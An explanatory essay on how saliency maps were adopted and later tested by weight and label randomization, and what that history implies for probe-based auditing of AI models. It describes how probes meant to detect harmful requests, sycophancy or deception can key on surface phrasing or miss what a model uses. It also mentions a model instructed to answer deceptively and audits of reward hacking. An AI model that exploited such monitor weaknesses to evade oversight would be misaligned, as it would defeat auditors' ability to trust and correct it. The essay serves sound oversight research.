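# What the validation history of saliency maps implies for probe-based AI auditing

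## Saliency maps, probes and the claims an audit makes

Saliency maps and probes are tools for examining neural networks, the trained programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. A saliency map gives each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a score meant to reflect how much it mattered to the network's output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "harmful request", from numbers the network computes while processing an input. Nobody writes a network's behaviour as rules, so its code explains little about why it gave a particular answer. People use both tools to try to find out what happens inside the network.

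Both tools also return a result for any network, and that result can look convincing while carrying little information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in an image without using a network or training data. Some maps looked strikingly like the outlines, and some hardly changed when the researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers. AI companies now run probes on language models in public use, and researchers propose such tools for audits. An auditor who receives a probe score needs a way to tell whether a quite different model would have received the same score.

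### A saliency map worked by hand

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes pixel brightnesses and returns a score for each class, such as "bird". A language model takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and returns a score for every possible next token. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function to the result. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input.

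The smallest useful model has two inputs and no middle layers:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0x₂

For the input (2, 5) the output is 6. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output to 6.3, while raising x₂ by any amount does nothing. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. Here it is (3, 0), so a gradient method would draw the first input bright and the second dark. A perturbation method, which alters the inputs and measures the output, gives the same result. Setting x₁ to zero takes the output from 6 to 0, and setting x₂ to zero leaves it at 6.

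Adebayo and colleagues use a linear model of this form to point out that its gradient is just its weights, so a model with different weights gets a different map. Swapping the 3 and the 0, for example, swaps the bright and dark inputs. A faulty tool that merely displayed the input values would draw x₂ brightest whatever the weights were, because 5 is larger than 2. Given a photograph, such a tool would produce an image resembling it, which a viewer might well find sensible.

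In larger networks, the gradient changes from input to input and describes only the effect of small changes to each input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that this first-order approximation is sometimes poor, and that perturbation methods can feed a model inputs unlike anything in its training.

### A probe worked by hand

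Suppose a layer of a language model produces just two activations, h₁ and h₂, for each request. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds the results. With weights (2, −1), the activations (1.5, 0.5) get the score 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the threshold is 1, the probe flags the request.

A probe has its own weights, separate from the language model's. To fit them, someone collects requests, labels each one harmful or harmless, records the language model's activations, and adjusts the probe's weights so that its scores match the labels. The language model stays fixed. A plain gradient map requires no such fitting, which adds a risk because a probe with enough weights can match almost any set of labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case, with 784 examples and 2,048 activations for each. An ordinary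 linear classifier would badly overfit such data, so the study first compressed each example's activations to 16 numbers.

Here are eight requests that the toy probe did not see in training, with scores from the weights above.

| Request | Activation | True label | Probe score | Flagged at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0.5) | harmful | 2.5 | yes |
| B | (1.2, 0.6) | harmful | 1.8 | yes |
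| C | (1.0, 0.8) | harmful | 1.2 | yes |
| D | (0.6, 0.8) | harmful | 0.4 | no |
| E | (1.1, 0.7) | harmless | 1.5 | yes |
| F | (0.7, 0.7) | harmless | 0.7 | no |
| G | (0.4, 0.6) | harmless | 0.2 | no |
| H | (0.2, 0.7) | harmless | −0.3 | no |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the probe flags, here three of four, or 75 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here one of four, or 25 percent. Both depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 1.6, the probe no longer flags the harmless case E, but it also misses the harmful case C, so recall falls to 50 percent.

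AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. The harmful case scores higher in 13 of the table's 16 such pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a false positive rate of 25 percent means about 250 false alarms for every harmful request.

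### Audits and filters

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit covers the company as well as its models, so it may examine information security, models that only employees use, and how managers decide whether a system is safe. The paper includes model internals among the things auditors should be able to see. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, though in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

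Outside assessors have since begun working inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. An audit can assess a company's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning high marks by exploiting the grading).

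Outsiders often cannot repeat the measurement. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If a probe score were redacted in this way, readers would have to trust that the auditor had tested the probe.

A probe used as a filter can be less reliable than one used in an audit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Google's language model that score one prompt at a time to detect requests that would help with cyberattacks. In one arrangement, prompts with low scores go through, those with high scores are flagged, and those in between go to a language model that is slower and uses more compute. Such a filter can miss a quarter of attacks and still be worth running,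 because it uses little compute and there are other defences behind it. But an audit's finding that a model does not deceive its users covers situations nobody has tried, and a probe with 75 percent recall that flags nothing would be weak evidence for it.

### Three claims behind one score

A high probe score might support any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the input contains certain information, that the model's internal state encodes it, or that the model uses it to produce its answer.

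The most modest claim is about the input, for example that "this request asks for help with something dangerous". Wrong verdicts on new requests refute it, especially when the wording sounds dangerous but the content is harmless, or the reverse. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for malicious prompts this way. Accuracy exceeded 98 percent on held-out prompts from the collections used in training, but the same kind of probe recognised only between 0 and 43 percent of the prompts in two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts. The researchers then had a language model replace only the dangerous content of harmful prompts, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless rewrites. Accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 percent when the researchers rephrased the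 rewrites to break up the original sentence patterns, which shows that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases, and for most pairs of datasets it exceeded 95 percent accuracy on familiar data. This result does not in itself undermine a claim about the input, such as that a request is dangerous. If counting words can identify dangerous requests, that only weakens the argument for taking the extra trouble to use a probe.

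The same result undermines a claim about the model's internal state, such as "while writing this reply, the model represents it as flattery". If a classifier given only the text does as well as the probe, the probe's success gives no reason to believe anything about the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* therefore counts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if its accuracy beats both a text-only classifier and always guessing the most common label.

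The advantage of probes over text-only classifiers varies a good deal. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A word-frequency classifier that read only the replies reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.97, and the probes improved on it by 0.03 to 0.08 for one model and by only 0.01 to 0.03 for another. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a much clearer gap. Its probes read the internal state of safety classifiers, models that label content as unsafe, to catch unsafe items the classifiers had missed. The probes caught 29 to 81 percent of those items, while a text-only control caught 7 to 56 percent. The control trailed by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six comparisons.

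Even when a probe clearly beats a word-count baseline, the claim needs careful wording. A network computes its activations from its input, so in an ordinary run they cannot hold information about the text that the text lacks. A probe can instead show that the network has put the information into a form that a simple classifier can read. Word counts are also a weak baseline, and a better text classifier might close a gap of a few hundredths.

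The strongest claim is that the model uses this information to choose its answer. But a network can carry information that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

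Testing whether a model uses the information a probe reads means changing the activations and observing the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe this way on Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into 16,384 simpler components and ranked them in two lists, the first by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and the second by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top components on the two lists overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only on the first list flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The model used part of what the probe was reading,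 but ranking components by the probe's weights alone did not identify that part.

If deleting the direction a probe reads affects a model no more than deleting a random direction, the claim that the model uses that information is doubtful. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found this in a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Probes could read off many facts about a puzzle, but deleting the probe's direction had effects comparable to deleting random directions. This doesn't fully refute the claim, because the information can survive the deletion, as it does with the toy probe. Deleting that probe's direction means subtracting from each activation the part that lies along (2, −1). Request A moves from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0), and all eight requests now score exactly zero. Yet the second number still tends to be larger for the harmful requests, and ranking by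 it alone gives an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than before. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that information also survived in real language models, even though deleting a probe's direction hurt performance more than any of 200 matched random deletions. An auditor should therefore train a second probe on the altered activations before concluding that the model can do without the information.

Some audits need not make the claim about use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that a detector that cannot distinguish recognising deception from causing it may still help, since it flags both and an investigator can follow up. That is a reasonable defence of using probes to find leads, but it does not apply to a clean result, because an investigator has nothing to follow up when the probe flags nothing.

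### Labels and missing answers

Probes and saliency maps differ mainly in what an auditor can check them against. An auditor can set aside labelled examples before training a probe and count its errors on them afterwards, as in the table above. Saliency maps usually have no list of right answers. The two-input model is an exception, since anyone can read its weights and see that the second input does nothing. Nobody can read a large image classifier that way, and anyone who already knew which pixels it relied on would not need the map. Asking people whether the bright region covers the bird is not a reliable check either. If a network recognises birds by the branches behind them, a correct map would highlight the branches, and most viewers would mark it wrong.

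Labels give probes an advantage over saliency maps, but only for properties that can be labeled. People can read a request and mark it harmful, and experimenters can record whether they told a model to lie. Datasets don't have labels for which information a model used to reach its answer, so neither probes nor saliency maps can be checked against labels on this question. To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, the auditor must alter the model's activations and see what happens to the output.

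## How saliency maps were adopted, 2009 to 2017

Between 2009 and 2017, researchers published more than a dozen methods for making saliency maps. A new method usually addressed a fault in an earlier one, such as producing speckled maps or leaving an important feature blank. Nobody had a list of the pixels a network actually used, so researchers judged new methods largely by looking at the maps.

### Gradient methods

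*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) used the gradient of the probability a classifier gives to a class as an explanation of a single prediction. Most existing techniques ranked features for a whole dataset, which can hide exceptions. In a study of chemicals that cause mutations, for instance, a molecular fragment called an epoxide generally raised the predicted risk, but the gradients showed no such effect in steroids, which matches established chemistry.

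Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image networks. Close to a given image, they reasoned, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. If S_c(x) is the network's score for class c on image x, the map is

M_c(x) = |∂S_c(x)/∂x|

and for a colour image they kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The computation takes one backward pass through the network. The maps tended to be speckled, however, and they went dark wherever the output had levelled off. Baehrens and colleagues had already run into the latter problem, because the gradient is zero at a point where the classifier's probability peaks.

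Guided backpropagation produced cleaner pictures by changing how the signal travels backward. Many image networks contain ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. When a computer works out a gradient, it blocks the backward signal at every ReLU whose input was negative on the forward pass. The "deconvolution" method of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is itself negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that deconvolution gave no recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network, and they combined the two rules. For three ReLUs with made-up numbers, the rules work like this:

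| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving on the backward pass | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Plain gradient passes on | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient. It therefore no longer measures how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and it leaves out evidence against the class.

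Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of its input to estimate how much the output would fall if that input went to zero. For the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0x₂ at the input (2, 5), the scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and 0 × 5 = 0. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) reported that multiplying by the input substantially improved saliency maps but did not solve the problem of zero gradients. The paper proposed DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

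Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the zero-gradient problem with a network that has one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both the plain gradient and gradient times input give x no credit, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

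IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output.

The linear model is easier still, because its gradient is (3, 0) everywhere. From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 5), the scores are

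IG₁ = (2 − 0) × 3 = 6
IG₂ = (5 − 0) × 0 = 0

The scores add up to 6, which is how much the output rises from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(2, 5) = 6. If the baseline is (1, 1) instead, the scores are 3 and 0, and the output rises by 3. The scores always add up to the change in output, so their total depends on the baseline. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 percent of the integral.

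The gradient-weighted class activation map, or Grad-CAM, addresses a different weakness. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, showed a network a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the guided backpropagation map for "cat" was almost identical to the one for "dog". They turned from pixels to the last convolutional layer, whose channels are small grids recording where in the image some pattern occurs. If A^k is the grid of channel k and y_c is the score for class c, the channel's weight α_k is the average of ∂y_c/∂A^k over all positions in the grid, and the map is

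L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in two common networks, and the heatmap for "cat" differs from the one for "dog". An older method, CAM, gave similar maps but worked only for networks with a particular final stage, so users of other networks had to modify and retrain them. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

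SmoothGrad returned to the speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a person. Their method adds random noise to the image n times and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise)

### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods need only the model's outputs. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability fell sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel of a late layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. This was an early sign that the feature a network represents most strongly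 need not be the one that most affects its answer.

Occlusion is slow, and the grey square is an arbitrary choice. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which works for any classifier. For an image, LIME

1. divides the picture into patches of similar pixels,
2. greys out random sets of patches and records the classifier's output for each altered picture,
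3. fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present, giving more weight to pictures close to the original, and
4. shows the patches with the largest weights, up to a limit K.

The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², where f is the classifier, g is the linear model, z is an altered picture, z′ lists which of its patches are present, and π(z) is larger for pictures nearer the original. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

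SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the output changes when input i arrives. The score of input i is its average change over all n! possible orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)]

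where v is the output when only the listed inputs are present. This handles inputs that matter only in combination, but an image has far too many orders to try, so SHAP relies on approximations.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses an optimiser to choose which part of an image to blur. The optimiser searches for a mask m, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "blur", that minimises the class score of the masked image plus a penalty λ‖1 − m‖₁ on the blurred area. The result is a small region whose removal lowers the score the most. An optimiser can also find odd patterns that confuse a network, so the method favours smooth masks.

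### What counted as evidence

Sharp saliency maps were persuasive because speckled ones looked like faulty measurements. Springenberg and colleagues offered side-by-side pictures as evidence for guided backpropagation. Smilkov and colleagues found no ground truth to measure against, so they looked through 200 random images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. They also chose the amount of noise by eye. They conceded that the speckle might accurately describe what the network was doing, in which case smoothing it away would make the map less accurate.

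Sharpness can also come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues warned that multiplying a map by the input image can add edges that are in the image but not in the map, and that if black pixels count as zero, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted. The near-identical cat and dog maps were another warning. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two objects a guided backpropagation map depicted, the workers were right 44 percent of the time, no better than chance. Multiplying the map by Grad-CAM raised this to 61 percent. Nobody had yet asked in print whether the sharp component depended on the network's training at all. In 2018 *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* reported readable guided backpropagation pictures from a network with random weights.

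Researchers could compare saliency maps by measuring how well they overlapped the object in an image. Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 contest for drawing boxes around objects, using saliency maps from a network trained without any boxes. With five guesses per image, they failed on 46.4 percent of the test set. Their 2012 entry, a system trained specifically for the task, had failed on 50.0 percent, and the 2013 winner failed on 29.9 percent. Simonyan and colleagues' result is impressive for a by-product of classification, but a colour-based segmentation program had extended each map across the rest of the object, so the score measures the map and the program together. On a similar task with one guess per image, Grad-CAM later reduced the error to 56.5 percent, from 61.1 percent for the plain gradient. That comparison included only methods that read a trained network. It did not test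 a bright blob in the middle of every photograph, which would also overlap many objects.

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such scores, because a network may legitimately use an object's surroundings, and a bad score could be the fault of the model or of the map. They argued instead from axioms, properties that any good method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature the function ignores gets zero.
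- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom, as the one-input network showed, and DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfies all three axioms. Such proofs don't depend on how the maps look, but they leave room for disagreement. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the averaging rule behind SHAP gives each input ½. Both sets of scores add up to the function's output, 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one of them seems somewhat subjective. They proved that integrated gradients is the only method that treats interchangeable inputs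 alike, but the proof covers only methods that use a single path from baseline to input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that later proofs are limited in a similar way, since each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

Implementation invariance requires only that networks that compute the same function get the same map. An edge detector meets this requirement because it ignores the network. No axiom on the list directly requires that a viewer be able to tell apart the maps of two very different networks.

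Stories of exposed mistakes were probably easier to remember than axioms. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment shows that a map can help people notice a simple, visible flaw. But nearly half the students had thought of snow without a map, and because the experiment did not include a sound classifier, it cannot show whether explanations would also have lowered trust in a good model.

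In some other cases, nobody had planted the flaw. LIME showed that a classifier relied on message-header words like "Posting" to tell atheist from Christian newsgroup messages. The classifier was 94 percent accurate on those messages but only 57 percent accurate on ordinary web pages about religion. Grad-CAM suggested that a network was telling doctors from nurses by face and hairstyle. After Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test rose from 82 to 90 percent. These successes are evidence that maps can help, but they don't show how often maps catch flaws, because researchers had little reason to publish the cases in which a map missed one.

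Some evaluations measured people's trust in the model. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) asked 13 people with no knowledge of the field which of two maps best described the object in a picture, and counted their votes as trust in the underlying model. A map could win a vote by outlining the object well, regardless of which parts of the picture the model had used.

Deletion scores came closer to testing the map against the model. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a 2015 test by Samek and colleagues that alters the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. A large fall suggests that those pixels mattered, but it may only reflect that the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. In a related test, Selvaraju and colleagues compared saliency maps with occlusion maps over 2,510 images, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. Grad-CAM scored 0.25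 and guided backpropagation 0.17. Both scores are low, and occlusion is itself a saliency method.

In a few tests, researchers knew which features a correct explanation should identify. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on simple text classifiers that used at most ten words per prediction, and it recovered more than 90 percent of those words. Shrikumar and colleagues made artificial DNA sequences in which the positive class contained two patterns and the negative class only one of them, so a network needed both to separate the classes. In their plotted example, DeepLIFT marked both patterns, while gradient times input missed one. These tests are the closest equivalent to the labelled examples an auditor can use to check a probe, but success on ten-word models and short patterns may not carry over to photographs.

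In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues asked whether their method gives different explanations for different models, and answered that a gradient follows its model "precisely by definition". This is true of the gradient's numerical values, but it does not apply to guided backpropagation, which is not a gradient. It also does not guarantee that a person can see the differences between models once the values are displayed as an image.

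### Who used the maps

Many of the methods came with free code. Smilkov and colleagues put more than 200 example images online with theirs, and Selvaraju and colleagues offered a web demonstration. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) collected several methods in one package, and Facebook's later Captum library covers most of them. In *Salience Maps*, a course text, Bau (2024) describes Grad-CAM as widely used in practice and integrated gradients as probably the most widespread gradient method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that by 2024 a Google Scholar search for "explainable AI" returned more than 200,000 results, a figure that reflects interest in the whole field rather than use of any one tool.

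Saliency maps were soon applied in areas where mistakes can harm people. *VisualBackProp* (2016) introduced a method for networks that steer cars and recommended it for debugging. In medicine, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) used class activation maps in *CheXNet* to mark the parts of a chest X-ray that most suggested pneumonia. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and hoped that specialists would use the maps to build trust in its predictions. Their evidence was one photograph in which the highlighted pixels seemed to be lesions.

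Some people also expected the law to require explanations. *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) argued that Europe's new data protection law would in effect entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) replied that the law's binding text granted no such right.

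The papers state the benefits they hoped to provide, mainly trust, debugging and insight, but why other people adopted the tools is largely a matter of inference. Two plausible reasons are that a plain gradient takes one backward pass and no retraining, and that people like a picture anyone can look at. The best record of actual use is the later *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), for which Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at companies and other organisations. It covers feature scores of this kind along with other types of explanation. Most of the deployments they found helped engineers debug the models they had built, rather than serving the people affected by the models' decisions. An engineer can follow up a misleading map by changing the data and testing again, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with the doctors and nurses, but a patient or loan applicant who receives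 the same map usually cannot.

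## Randomizing the model and the labels, 2018

If a saliency map explains a particular network, a very different network should usually get a different map. By 2018 several groups had found that some popular methods broke this rule or had related faults.

In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, studied pictures meant to show what a single neuron responds to. Each picture depends on the selected neuron and on a record of which units the image switched on during the forward pass. When they kept the record but selected a different neuron at random, or a random mixture of all the neurons, the pictures for deep layers barely changed. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* describes a similar problem. A tiny alteration to a photograph of a panda made a network label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient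 map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested for the opposite fault, maps that change when they should not. They built two networks that always gave the same answers, although one took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. A similar change to the linear model f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0x₂ would be to subtract 1 from each input and add 3 to the output to compensate. The input (2, 5) becomes (1, 4) and the output is still 6, but gradient times input now gives x₁ a score of 3 instead of 6. Integrated gradients had the same fault when its baseline was fixed at zero. Guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, so it passed the test.

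In the first half of 2018, a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, proposed a more direct check, replacing a network's weights with random numbers. It claimed broadly that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, traced much of the similarity to how the workshop paper had compared maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which followed at the end of the year, added a second test, compared maps more carefully and reached the narrower conclusion that some methods fail and others pass.

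### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran the model randomization test mainly on Inception v3, a network for classifying photographs. The trained version has the right class among its top five guesses 93.9 percent of the time. They randomized it from the output downward, a procedure they call cascading randomization:

1. Compute the map for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top block, which computes the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
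3. Randomize the next block down as well, compute the map again, and continue until all 17 blocks are random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

The first replacement makes the class scores meaningless, although the blocks below still hold the pattern detectors they learned in training. After the last replacement, the network retains nothing it learned. If the map still looks the same, it can depend only on the photograph, the network's architecture and the saliency method.

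The researchers drew the random weights from a narrow bell curve and got the same results with a uniform distribution. They repeated the test on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They also randomized one layer at a time, while leaving the rest intact, to find out which layers each kind of map depends on. These results broadly matched those of the cascade.

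It is not obvious how to measure whether two maps are similar. One difficulty is that most methods give each pixel a sign as well as a size. Roughly speaking, a positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it, but many displays show only the size. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation with signs, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order from most negative to most positive. It is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders.
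- Spearman rank correlation without signs, which orders the pixels by size alone.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two maps window by window, as software does when it looks for duplicate images.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which describe each region of a picture by the directions of its edges.

To calibrate the measures, they compared the maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and every average was within 0.005 of zero. This shows that unrelated pictures don't produce high values by chance. The calibration did not cover a case that turned out to matter, in which two maps have only the photograph in common.

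### Results by method

| Method | Appearance after randomization | Rank correlation with signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Fell to about zero | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Same as without signs, since it has no negative scores | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Unchanged | Hardly changed | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Unchanged | Hardly changed | Failed |
| Integrated gradients | Much the same | Fell to about zero | Mixed |
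| Gradient times input | Much the same | Fell to about zero | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation failed most clearly. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps for a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, once with its trained weights and once with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who received the second could not have told from it that the network was untrained.

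Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, so it could easily inherit the fault. Its result is less certain, however, because a conference reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero. Multiplying by zero should have blanked that corner, so the researchers may have made a coding error. Such an error wouldn't affect the result for guided backpropagation alone.

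Grad-CAM also passed less clearly than the plain gradient did. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because a coarse heatmap with large smooth areas scores well on SSIM even after the bright spot moves, but the researchers do not say.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. In both methods' maps of a test photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomized, and the correlation without signs stayed high. With signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The scores therefore depended on the weights, but a person looking at an unsigned map would probably not have noticed.

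These results concern gradient methods and their modifications, so they are not grounds for rejecting perturbation methods such as occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test. After a reviewer complained that every method in the submission was a version of the gradient, the researchers added plots for Fong and Vedaldi's blurring method but drew no conclusion from them. An occlusion map consists of changes in the network's output, so random outputs would very likely alter it. The effect on LIME is harder to predict because LIME colours patches whose borders follow the outlines in the photograph, and those outlines would survive any change to the network.

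### Shuffling the labels

A network with random weights is an extreme case, since nobody would deploy one. The data randomization test uses a trained network that has learned nothing true about its task. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images, so one picture of a 3 might be labeled "7" and the next "0". They then trained networks on the shuffled sets until the networks' predictions matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of the training images.

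No rule connects the images to the shuffled labels, so a network can only reach this accuracy by memorising each image's label. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that large networks can do this. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing. The researchers compared saliency maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps of the same test images from one trained on shuffled labels.

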